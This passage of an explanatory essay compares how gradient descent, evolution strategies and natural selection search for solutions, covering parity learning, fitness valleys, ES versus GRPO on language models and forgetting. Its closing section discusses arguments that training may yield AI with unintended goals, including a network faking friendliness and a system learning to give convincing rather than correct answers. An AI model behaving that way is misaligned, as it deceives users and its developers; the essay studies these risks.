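With 8 bits of precision, ρ is 1/256, so the imitation works for batches of fewer than 32 examples. The second limit applies to batches above some multiple of 65,536 examples, and the multiple grows slowly with the size of the network and the length of training. Between these sizes, we know only that SGD can do at least as much as statistical queries, as it can at any batch size.

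The imitation works because each example in a batch contributes 1/b to an average. If the precision is fine enough, rounding the average to the nearest multiple of 1/b gives an exact count of the examples with a given property. The algorithm narrows the property until only one example in a batch fits, then reads that example bit by bit.

This result has little bearing on ordinary training, because somebody has to build the other learning algorithm into the network beforehand. The initial weights form a circuit that runs, say, Gaussian elimination. SGD only writes data into weights reserved for that purpose, and the circuit does the rest of the computation. Abbe and colleagues say that the construction "doesn't look anything like deep learning in current practice". It proves that there can be no general theorem that SGD is unable to learn parity, but it doesn't show that a network starting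 from ordinary random weights would learn it.

### How ordinary networks learn small parities

Ordinary networks can learn parity when it depends on only a few inputs. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks with 10, 20 or 30 inputs, of which two, three or four mattered. The main tests covered 15 network configurations, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024 and three kinds of random starting weights. In every combination, at least a fifth of the runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates tried.

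With k hidden inputs out of n, the number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. This is close to the best possible for statistical-query methods, which need on the order of nᵏ queries. The search is therefore feasible only when k is small. For n = 1,000, nᵏ is a billion when k is 3 and 10³⁰ when k is 10.

Most of the networks showed no visible improvement for a long time and then learned the task suddenly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to think that SGD was not searching at random for the right set. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, though some would have in a random search. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and hardly on which examples the network saw. Making the network wider also stopped helping beyond a certain size, although a random search would have benefited from more parallel attempts.

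The gradient contains a faint trace of the hidden set from the start. Take a single unit that is active when the sum of its inputs, each +1 or −1, is at least zero. Apart from its sign, the slope for the weight on input i is the average of y × xᵢ over all examples, counting those that don't activate the unit as zero. If input i is in the hidden set, y × xᵢ is the parity of the other k − 1 hidden inputs. If it isn't, y × xᵢ is a parity of k + 1 inputs. The unit's activation is a majority vote of its inputs, and majority votes correlate more with parities of fewer inputs, so the slope is slightly steeper for inputs in the hidden set.

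For 31 inputs, the formula for majority votes gives these sizes:

| Hidden inputs | Slope for a hidden input | Slope for any other input | Examples needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.072 | 0.0025 | About 200 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.0003 | About 200,000 |

Every wrong parity still scores zero, but SGD can make progress without testing complete parities. The network's units respond to sums of inputs, and SGD slowly enlarges the weights on the inputs that determine the parity. The loss barely changes until those weights are clearly larger than the others. In a simplified network that Barak and colleagues could analyse exactly, the error stays above 49% for nearly all the time before the task is solved, and this share of the time approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows.

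The favourable scaling didn't hold with more inputs, as the power of n became larger. Barak and colleagues suspect that the weights drift away from their starting values before SGD has seen enough examples to pick out the right inputs.

### Long climbs without valleys

Parity is hard because there is no slope to follow. Other landscapes have an uphill step available everywhere except at the peak and still take too long to climb. Consider three switches whose settings have fitness 0 to 7 in this order:

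000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

Each setting differs from the next by one switch, so a search can always improve by flipping one switch until it reaches the peak at 100. That peak is one flip away from 000, but a search that starts at 000 and takes the smallest improvement each time visits all eight settings. With n switches, the same pattern allows an uphill walk of 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

A population that always adopted the fittest mutant would go straight from 000 to 100, so this example is easy for some kinds of selection. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) uses harder landscapes. These also have a single peak, and from every starting point some uphill path reaches it in fewer than n steps, where n is the number of sites. But if beneficial mutations arise at random and take over one at a time, the expected number of steps grows roughly as e to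 the power n^(1/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 steps for 1,000 sites and 10⁴³ for a million.

The same work gives a broader result for the NK model, in which the fitness contribution of each of N sites depends on K other sites. Even for K = 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to any local peak is exponentially long. Under a standard but unproven assumption in computer science, no evolutionary process of any kind, including one that makes large jumps, can reach a local peak on all such landscapes in polynomial time.

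Artem Kaznatcheev developed this theory further in 2019, presenting computational complexity as a basic constraint on evolution. In *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Strimbu (2019) tested one long, winding landscape under more realistic rules than always adopting the fittest mutant, and the results agreed with the theory. On hard landscapes, a population could keep adapting indefinitely even in a constant environment. Lenski's bacteria were still adapting after 61,500 generations, which is consistent with this, but a large supply of ordinary small improvements could also explain it.

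It is unclear how often real landscapes are hard. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) treats this as a question about structure, since some landscapes with a single peak are quick to climb and others aren't. Very long climbs also face a practical limit. If a climb of 10⁴³ steps raises fitness tenfold in total, the average step raises it by about one part in 10⁴³, and chance would hide such a difference in any real population. This is the same problem as with parity, where progress is too small to measure.

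These results don't transfer directly to gradient descent, because they are about setting switches to reach an exact peak, whereas training adjusts continuous weights and usually stops when the loss is good enough.

### How far the limits coincide

Natural selection in Valiant's model and gradient descent with large batches have essentially the same limit when the target is the parity of a hidden set of input bits and the inputs are uniformly random. Both depend on averages that barely change with the hidden set. Gradient descent gets far more averages per iteration, one for each weight, but the number of possible sets grows so quickly with the number of input bits that this makes only a modest difference.

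A rough calculation shows that even a large advantage in queries extends the search only modestly. In the analysis of Abbe and colleagues, T steps on a network with p parameters count as at most T × p queries, so Kimi K2's 231,000 pretraining steps with a trillion parameters would come to about 2 × 10¹⁷. The 2 to 3 billion human ancestors and their relatives since the split from chimpanzees would supply one query each. If every query ruled out a million parities, the training run, with roughly a hundred million times as many queries, could search all the subsets of about 77 inputs, compared with about 51 for the human lineage.

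Gradient descent and evolution have different limits in principle, because small-batch SGD can use individual examples while evolution in Valiant's model uses only total performance. In practice, this difference matters only for a network with a suitable algorithm already built in.

These limits also apply to an unknown member of a large class of targets. They don't rule out any particular trait or skill, whose structure may make partial success useful. Anyone arguing that evolution or training can't produce some ability therefore has to show that the ability resembles parity, not just that it is difficult.

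### Making partial progress count

One remedy is to reward intermediate results. Suppose the hidden set contains 15 of 30 inputs, so there are about 155 million possible sets. If the environment first rewards the parity of two of the hidden inputs, a search needs to try at most 435 pairs. If it then rewards adding each further hidden input, there are 28 candidates for the third, 27 for the fourth, and so on. Finding the whole set takes at most 721 trials.

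Valiant proposes that evolution builds complex mechanisms in stages, a process he calls "evolvable target pursuit". Functions that evolved earlier serve as inputs for later ones, so circuits of any complexity can arise as long as each layer is useful by itself. The theory sets limits on how much can evolve in a single stage, but it doesn't predict whether the next stage will be useful in a given environment.

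Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured a similar effect in gradient training. They trained a network to give the parity of the slopes in a group of k images, each showing a line sloping up or down. Training on parity alone was much slower than training that also used the correct slope for each image, and it made no progress on larger groups. Training with the slope labels took only 2,500 steps, whereas they allowed 20,000 steps without them.

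The final answer is a poor guide because the effect of one slope on it depends on all the others. If the network multiplies its guesses to get its answer, and each guess has a correlation of 0.2 with the true slope, the signal about any one image in a group of four shrinks to about 0.2³, or 0.008. Labelling each image separately avoids this loss.

A curriculum, which orders the training examples from easy to hard, can work by changing the distribution of the inputs. Suppose each input is 0 with a probability of 90% instead of 50%. A guess with no wrong inputs that includes none, one, two or all three of the hidden ones then has a correlation of 0.51, 0.64, 0.80 or 1 with the correct answer. Each correct addition raises the correlation, so a search could find the hidden inputs this way and keep them when the probability changes to 50%. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* cites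 attacks on a cryptographic problem called learning with errors, where specially chosen inputs also made gradients more informative. It adds that one can often derive such inputs from less favourable ones.

Worked reasoning steps can do the same for a language model. If the training text gives the running parity after each hidden input, every step depends only on the previous result and one new input, so the model can learn a simple rule and apply it 15 times. The steps supply information that the final answers don't provide in a usable form. Either somebody has to know the steps already, or the model has to produce them by itself often enough for a reward on the final answer to reinforce them.

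## Where the two methods find different solutions

Neither gradient descent nor evolution can learn the parity of a large hidden subset of input bits by small steps. On other problems, one method may reach a solution that the other misses, or both may reach the same score with solutions that work differently internally. These differences may come from the search method, but the objective and the starting point can matter just as much.

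### Programs and network structures

A line of a program can add two numbers or multiply them, with no operation in between, so the score has no slope for gradient descent to follow when making that choice. An evolutionary algorithm can swap one operation for the other and run the program again.

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved machine-learning algorithms from empty programs. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions, and one that changed the memory after each training example. The programs were built from basic mathematical operations, such as adding vectors or multiplying matrices. At each step, the search took a small random group from the population, copied the best program in that group with a mutation, and deleted the oldest program in the population.

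Some tests used data from small random networks. An evolved program could store the right weights as constants if it had only one such network to imitate. When there were many, it had to learn new weights each time, and the search, which used no gradients itself, produced a two-layer network that learned by backpropagation. Other runs used pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The best evolved program, which also used gradients, reached about 84% accuracy, compared with 82% for a hand-designed two-layer network and 78% for a linear classifier. These were tiny networks working on compressed images.

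*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used program evolution to find optimisers for large networks. The search started from a version of Adam and produced Lion, which uses only the sign of a running average of the gradients. Lion stores one running average per weight, while Adam stores two. In more recent systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes the changes to a program. These systems have been used to speed up AI training, among other uses. They are hybrids of the two methods, because the model that proposes the mutations was trained by gradient descent.

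Gradient methods can also handle some discrete choices. To choose between adding and multiplying, for example, a designer can have the network compute a weighted mixture of the two, train the weights, and then keep only the operation with the larger weight. But the designer has to list the options in advance, and the network has to run all of them during training.

### How populations cross fitness valleys

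Suppose one mutation lowers fitness by 1%, but adding a second raises it to 10% above the original. Small-step gradient descent on a fixed loss would not cross this kind of fitness valley. *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways a population can cross it.

In a small population, the harmful mutation can take over by genetic drift, after which the second mutation is an improvement. In a large population, the second mutation can arise while the harmful one is still rare. Each carrier of the harmful mutation leaves 0.99 carriers on average in the next generation, so one carrier starts a line of about 100 carriers on average (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) before the line dies out. If one of them gets the second mutation, the two mutations can spread together.

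If each mutation occurs once in a million births and a new pair has a 10% chance of taking over, the probability that a harmful mutation leads to a crossing is 100 × 0.000001 × 0.1, or one in 100,000. The table shows the resulting waiting times.

| Population size | Main route | Average wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Drift | About 2 million |
| 1,000 | Second mutation in a rare carrier | About 100 million |
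| 1 million | Second mutation in a rare carrier | About 100,000 |
| 100 million | Second mutation in a rare carrier | About 1,000 |

The wait is longest at around 1,000 individuals, where selection reliably removes the harmful mutation but few carriers arise. In large populations, each further harmful step of the same kind multiplies the wait by about 10,000. Weissman and colleagues found that large populations can still cross wide valleys quickly if the intermediate types are almost as fit as the original. In sexual populations, recombination can bring the two mutations together, but it can also separate them.

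Evolutionary algorithms can also jump across a valley by changing several variables at once. With 100 switches and a 1% chance of flipping each, a mutation flips the right two and no others about once in 27,000 tries. Evolution strategies (ES) are less suited to such jumps because they keep no individual candidates. Their updates can also be far shorter than their mutations, as in the experiments of Dailey and colleagues. Even if a candidate landed beyond a valley, such an update would cover little of the distance.

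### Why gradient descent meets fewer traps than expected

Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) argue in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that local minima are less of a danger to gradient descent than drawings of a loss with one or two parameters suggest. Where all the slopes are zero, gradient descent is trapped only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If it curves downwards in even one, the point is a saddle and there is a way out.

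If each curvature were independently as likely to be positive as negative, one in 1,024 points where the gradient is zero would be a local minimum with 10 parameters, and about one in 10³⁰ with 100. Real curvatures aren't independent, and they are more often positive where the loss is low, so the local minima that do exist tend to be fairly good solutions. Dauphin and colleagues found this pattern in small networks, but their result doesn't prove that large ones have no bad minima.

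Saddles can still slow training down. For the loss x² − y² and a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies y by 1.2. A search that starts at y = 0.001 needs 38 steps to reach y = 1, and one that starts at exactly y = 0 never leaves the saddle. The noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) usually prevents a search from getting stuck this way.

Extra dimensions can help evolution in the same way, since a longer genome offers more possible routes around a valley. A two-dimensional drawing therefore exaggerates both the risk that gradient descent will get stuck and the need for evolution to cross valleys.

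### Objectives that lead away from the solution

An objective is deceptive if improving the score on it leads the search away from the solution. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. In the harder of two mazes, this led them into dead ends that were near the exit in a straight line but far from it along the corridors.

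The other version, novelty search, ignored the exit. It rewarded each robot for a large average distance between its final position and the nearest final positions of other robots. Once the population had explored one dead end, stopping there again scored low, so the search spread through the maze. Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for rewarding closeness to the exit and 4 for selecting parents at random.

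Both versions used the same evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, so the difference came from the objective. Gradient descent on the distance to the exit would lead to the same dead ends. Gradient-based reinforcement learning can also reward exploration, and later researchers added a novelty reward to evolution strategies.

Novelty search works well only when there are few enough kinds of behaviour to explore. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of their maze, robots could score as novel by wandering into empty space, and the search rarely found the exit.

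### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output but arose in different ways. The evolved networks come from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by choosing one or more of 15 images as parents for the next set. Users had no fixed target and could change direction when something interesting appeared, such as an egg that began to look like a teapot.

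Each picture comes from one small network. The network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour values. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture. A researcher can also draw each unit's activity as an image to see how the network builds up the final picture.

Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and rearranged it into regular layers without changing its calculations. They then used SGD to train a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull pixel by pixel, and the two pictures look identical.

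The networks are very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the SGD network, the intermediate images are an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network changes the height of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, while changing single weights in the SGD network distorts the picture in disorderly ways.

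Kumar and colleagues call the SGD pattern a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. They checked whether the disorder appeared only because of which units they looked at, but it remained when they combined the units in other ways, when they moved the weights in random directions, and when they used a more standard type of unit.

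The paper examines only the skull and two other pictures in depth, all among the notable discoveries from a site with thousands. It also shows only a selection of the weight changes, although Kumar and colleagues published the full set and say the examples are broadly representative.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradients either. The Picbreeder networks grew from smaller ones, people chose the parents, and there was no fixed target. The SGD network had a fixed structure and was trained to match one picture, and nothing in its loss rewarded symmetry inside the network. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce the same disorder when they pursue a single fixed objective, and they suggest that SGD might produce less of it when used to search for novelty. Testing this would require running both methods with and without a fixed target, starting from the same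 networks.

It is also uncertain whether the finding applies to language models. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but made a mistake with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and they accept that such errors may disappear as models grow. They argue that the internal disorder could remain, since the SGD-trained network also produces a perfect-looking skull despite its disordered internals.

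### Which problems a language model can solve after ES or RL

Comparisons on language models are easier to control because ES and RL can start from the same weights and use the same rewards. The RL method is again usually GRPO.

Researchers measure both pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, but its pass@32 is 97%. If training makes it solve one problem every time and the other never, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@32 falls to 50%.

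Several studies have found such narrowing after RL. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) report that ES can avoid it. They compared the two methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. RL usually did better with one answer per problem, the two were about equal with two answers, and ES did better with more. With larger numbers of answers, some RL-trained models did worse than their untrained versions, but no ES-trained model did.

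Hayes and colleagues also counted the problems that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model gained or lost the ability to solve on three harder tests. With ES it gained 84 and lost 24, while with RL it gained 52 and lost 106. Since ES also gained more problems, a failure to train the model can't explain its smaller losses. On more than a quarter of the problems lost with RL, the model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time.

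Some of the researchers also developed this version of ES. In the harder tests, the RL models were public ones trained by other groups, so differences in training recipes could explain part of the gap. A separate group, Ba, Zheng and colleagues, ran both methods with equal computation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026). The table gives the average pass@1 and pass@32 as percentages. The first three models were trained on GSM8K, and the last on harder mathematics.

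| Model | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

The results point in the same direction as those of Hayes and colleagues, but the differences are small. GRPO has the higher pass@1 for every model, and ES has the higher pass@32. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ES lowered pass@1 slightly and hardly changed pass@32, so it may have preserved that model's range of answers partly by learning less. Training the DeepSeek model with ES for the first half and GRPO for the second gave a pass@1 of 52.3%, which was close to the best, and a pass@32 of 79.2%, which was the highest. The same order gave no such advantage for the GSM8K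 models.

The reason ES keeps a wider range of answers is not settled. Both methods optimise the average reward, which doesn't favour having several ways to solve a problem. GRPO directly increases the probability of sampled answers that scored well, so common correct answers can displace rare ones. ES instead changes the weights to improve the average reward over a range of nearby models.

Averaging the reward over a cloud of perturbed weights favours solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. Suppose the reward has a narrow bell-shaped peak of height 1 and width 0.1, and a broad one of height 0.8 and width 2. With σ = 1 and a single parameter, the average reward is about 0.10 at the narrow peak and 0.72 at the broad one, so ES favours the broad peak. Hayes and colleagues suggest that such robust regions also contain a wider range of answers, but tolerance to weight changes doesn't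 by itself guarantee this.

Ba and colleagues offer a mathematical argument based on differences between candidates. If one candidate solves a problem 90% of the time and another solves it 10% of the time, taking one answer from each gives at least one correct answer 91% of the time. Taking two answers from a single model that succeeds half the time does so 75% of the time. But ES ends with a single model, so for their proof they have to assume that the update preserves enough of the population's advantage.

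### How different the weights are

ES changes the weights much more than GRPO does. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in sequence. After the first task, ES had moved the weights a distance of 87.3 and GRPO 1.0, although the two models had similar accuracy. About 88% of the weights hardly changed under GRPO, compared with 4% under ES. Ba and colleagues found a smaller difference, with ES moving the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO.

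The movement under ES again matches a random walk, which with the settings of Hoy and colleagues would cover

α√(Td/N) = 0.00075 × √(100 × 4,000,000,000/30) ≈ 86.6

where T is the number of iterations. Ba and colleagues also reset the changed weights to their original values, starting with the smallest changes. Accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable until they had reset a very large share of them.

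The two changes are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Random movement alone would produce a small cosine, but if the ES change consisted of the whole GRPO change plus random movement, the cosine would be about 1/87, or 0.011. ES therefore moved only about 1% as far as GRPO in GRPO's direction. The two methods seem to have improved the model through largely different changes, unless most of GRPO's movement was also irrelevant to the task.

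Even so, Hoy and colleagues found no drop in performance between the two solutions. When they mixed the two models' weights in different proportions, the mixtures scored about as well as the originals or better. This fits a landscape with a broad region of good solutions, where ES drifts far from the starting point and GRPO stays near it.

### Whether ES makes models forget

Random movement that doesn't affect the trained task could still damage other abilities. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle from the earlier ES experiments. Under ES, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, fell by about 10% from its peak and kept falling after Countdown performance had levelled off. The HellaSwag score stayed stable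 under GRPO.

They also disagree with Qiu and colleagues about which method learns better. GRPO did better in seven of their eight comparisons. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on Countdown, they report 15.2% for ES and 37.6% for GRPO, whereas Qiu and colleagues reported 16.8% and 13.0%. The ES results nearly match, so the disagreement here is mostly about GRPO's performance, which probably depends on its settings and implementation.

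The forgetting result came from one model, one training task and one test of earlier abilities. Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) tested more combinations of these in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies* and found that the losses were often temporary. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the HellaSwag score fell by 8 percentage points over 300 iterations and then recovered. Across all the combinations, the median change in earlier abilities was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO. GRPO could also cause severe forgetting, as when training on logic puzzles lowered the model's score on school mathematics.

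Larger populations reduced the forgetting. With 30 candidates, earlier abilities fell by 5.2 points on average. With 128 they fell by 0.6, and with 256 they rose by 0.3, while the gain on Countdown stayed about the same or grew slightly. The random-walk explanation predicts this, since a larger population makes the weights drift less. Schweighofer and colleagues also got most of the benefit with 30 candidates by pulling the weights back towards their starting values. Their group overlaps with the developers of the ES method, but the results don't simply favour ES, since standard ES caused more forgetting than GRPO on average.

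Hoy and colleagues got mixed results after training on four tasks. ES lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.8. On an instruction-following test, ES raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3. A single run with a Llama model showed clearer forgetting under ES. Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% as the model learned three further tasks, while under GRPO it rose slightly.

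Ba and colleagues found that ES mostly preserved other abilities, and they attribute the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw to overfitting on only 200 training examples. Schweighofer and colleagues also used 200 examples, yet larger populations nearly eliminated the average loss of other abilities, so the size of the training set can't be the whole explanation. The evidence fits the view that ES tends to drift, and that the effect of this drift depends on the population size, the length of training and the task.

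Gradient methods also differ among themselves. Schweighofer and colleagues cite several studies in which RL caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, although both use backpropagation. Forgetting can therefore depend on the type of training signal as well as on whether the method uses gradients.

### Random networks that fit the data

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested networks found without any search. Its method, guess and check, draws random weights until a network classifies every training image correctly. These networks did about as well on new images as networks trained with SGD to a similar loss, which suggests that the search method does not strongly determine the solution.

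Guess and check is possible only for very small problems. If each answer were a coin toss, fitting 32 images with two possible labels would take about 4 billion guesses, and fitting 64 would take the square of that. Chiang and colleagues used at most a few dozen images. They also tried a more efficient method that changes weights and keeps the improvements. This method also generalised much as SGD did on small data sets.

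Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, estimated the result of random sampling for larger training sets, typically 10,000 images with two classes. Two networks counted as equivalent if they gave the same labels to a test set of about 100 images. The researchers compared how often SGD reached each set of labels with how often random weights would produce it, counting only networks that fit the training data. They used a mathematical approximation for the random-weight probabilities because direct sampling was impossible. The two probabilities were strongly correlated over many orders of magnitude.

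A likely explanation is that some behaviours occupy far more of the weight space than others, so any method that finds a network fitting the data will probably reach one of these common behaviours. On this view, the architecture and the data determine most of the result, and the choice of optimiser matters less.

In a parallel from biology, *The structure of the genotype–phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution of non-coding RNA* (Dingle, Schaper and Louis, 2015) compared natural RNA molecules with random sequences. Random sampling predicted several properties of the natural molecules' folded shapes well, without any model of selection. Natural selection may have acted mainly on shapes that were already common among random sequences.

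However, *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) later found an effect of SGD even in small problems. It compared randomly sampled networks with SGD-trained ones, all of which fit a small training set perfectly. Wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under random sampling, while deeper networks generalised worse under both. The benefit of width therefore came from the optimiser, and the harm from depth came from the architecture.

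None of these tests used a network close to the size of a language model, and matching test scores are weak evidence that two networks have the same internal structure. The two skull networks produce identical images, so they would count as the same solution in a test of their outputs.

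## Arguments from human evolution to trained AI systems

Human evolution is the only known case in which a search process produced general intelligence, so writers on AI risk often use it to predict how trained AI systems will turn out. They make two main arguments. The first is that natural selection favoured fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things, so training may also produce systems with goals that nobody intended. The second is that human abilities grew far faster than genes could change, so AI abilities might outrun the process that trains them. Both arguments depend on which part of AI development corresponds to evolution.

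### A small genome and a large network

Natural selection changes genomes, which control how a brain grows and how it learns from experience. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons even at one bit each. Gradient descent adjusts every weight of a network directly, with no growth or learning stage in between. Kimi K2's trillion weights would take up about 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each, some 2,700 times as much as the human genome.

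Yudkowsky and Soares think this difference matters for traits such as honesty and friendship. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to produce that appearance. A genome had no room for a complete guide to lying, and people had to seem honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. A network trained by gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it could produce friendly conversation without any friendly motive, just as it could predict what drunk people will say without being drunk.

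*Human Values Are Contingent* makes a similar guess about empathy. Our ancestors had similar brains, so they could predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, and some of the pain they imagined carried over into their own feelings. A network doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it can't use this shortcut in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that empathy's actual origins are probably more complex. A network's extra capacity could also help, because a network large enough to fake friendship is also large enough to represent in detail what people value. The difference in size is a reason to expect training and evolution to produce different minds, but it doesn't by itself make the trained ones worse.

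### Which part of AI development resembles evolution

The simplest mapping matches evolution with training. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, also matches human learning with in-context learning, in which a model uses information and examples in its current input without changing its weights. People can learn a skill from an explanation or a few examples, and so can a language model in context, while gradient descent needs a large data set. Evolution and pretraining are both slow, and both can erase old abilities while adding new ones. One of Buckman's readers gives the example of our ancestors losing the ability to breathe under water.

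Buckman concedes that large language models already have more parameters than human DNA has letters, and that a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn. A model also usually loses what it learned in context when the session ends, whereas a person can remember a lesson for decades.

Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares training to human learning rather than to evolution. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) The genome then corresponds to the code for building and training the network, and the engineers who write that code correspond to evolution. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses a similar mapping, in which the closest counterpart to evolution is an automated search over network designs and training settings.

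| In humans | Buckman's mapping | Byrnes's and Pope's mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training | Design of the network and training code, by engineers or automated search |
| Genome | Trained weights | Training code |
| Learning during a lifetime | In-context learning | Training |

Byrnes expects people to keep designing learning algorithms themselves. His reason is that automated search works best on designs that are complicated but take little compute to test, while learning algorithms are simple in principle and take a lot of compute to run. He also points out that people invented all the well-known learning algorithms. The optimiser Lion is a partial exception, since an evolutionary search developed it from a version of Adam.

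Whether training is better compared to evolution or to lifetime learning depends partly on how human minds develop. In a discussion started by CuriousApe11 (2023), *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, Byrnes argues that evolution mostly produced a learning algorithm, but notes that Steven Pinker and others give lifetime learning a smaller role. If much of human thought is innate, evolution did more of what training does for a network. Charlie Steiner adds that evolution may be the better comparison for future systems that learn a lot about how to learn.

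Pretraining both teaches facts and words, which people learn during their lives, and builds an ability to learn from context, whose human counterpart is largely inherited. Comparing pretraining to evolution or to lifetime learning can therefore suit one question and mislead on another.

### The argument about goals

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they offer evolution as a cautionary tale for anyone who assumes that selecting friendly responses will produce friendly AI. The argument has four steps:

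1. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves in later generations.
2. It produced humans, who mostly don't try to spread their genes. Many use contraception, for example.
3. Training resembles natural selection in the relevant way, because both favour whatever inner workings produce successful behaviour.
4. Training a system for a goal therefore need not produce a system that holds that goal.

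One clear mismatch is enough to support the claim that AI systems *need not* want to minimise their loss. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* sets out a stronger version of the argument, which concludes that they *will not* want to, but a single case can't establish that. To reach their prediction of disaster, Yudkowsky and Soares add further claims, including that developers will overlook some mismatches and be unable to correct others.

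**Premise 1.** *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution isn't a person and has no goals, but grants that the argument works just as well if fitness is treated as a loss function. A harder problem is how to describe what selection favoured. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI between an optimist and a pessimist, the optimist says that selection favoured finding mates, gathering food, making allies and avoiding disease. Humans want most of those things, so on this description selection largely produced what it favoured.

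The same choice arises in AI. Suppose developers want correct answers, but raters reward answers that look correct. If the system learns to give convincing answers, the developers could say afterwards that they trained for those, but this wouldn't help them get correct ones. The argument is about the gap between the system's goals and those its developers intended.

**Premise 2.** Humans don't pursue fitness as such, but Pope disputes what this shows. Pope argues that people today learn from birth in the modern world, so ancient and modern humans are more like two networks trained separately on different data than one network trained on the savannah and then deployed in cities, and it isn't surprising that they behave differently.

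This is right about learned behaviour, but the genes behind hunger and pleasure have changed much less than our surroundings. A sweet taste was once a good guide to nourishing food but is now a poor one. Pope himself compares the genome's reward system to the reward that developers choose, and this comparison implies that a reward that works well in one environment can produce unwanted behaviour in another.

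Humans also had little chance to adopt fitness as a goal. Nobody had heard of DNA before the nineteenth century, and selection couldn't favour a motive that depended on a concept no brain had. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, so it can represent its developers' intentions. That removes one obstacle to adopting those intentions as goals, although a model could understand them without pursuing them.

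In *The Standard Analogy*, the optimist's main objection to premise 3 is that training gives much more detailed feedback than natural selection, where the only feedback is which genes spread. Developers can specify the desired output for billions of inputs, which rules out many unwanted solutions.

Defenders of the argument say it needs only an outer process that selects on behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares describe both evolution and gradient descent as blindly adjusting inner parameters to produce a required outward behaviour. Suppose developers train a robot in mazes whose exit is always in the top right corner. A robot that looks for exits and one that heads for the top right corner earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either. This is true whether the search uses gradients or mutations.

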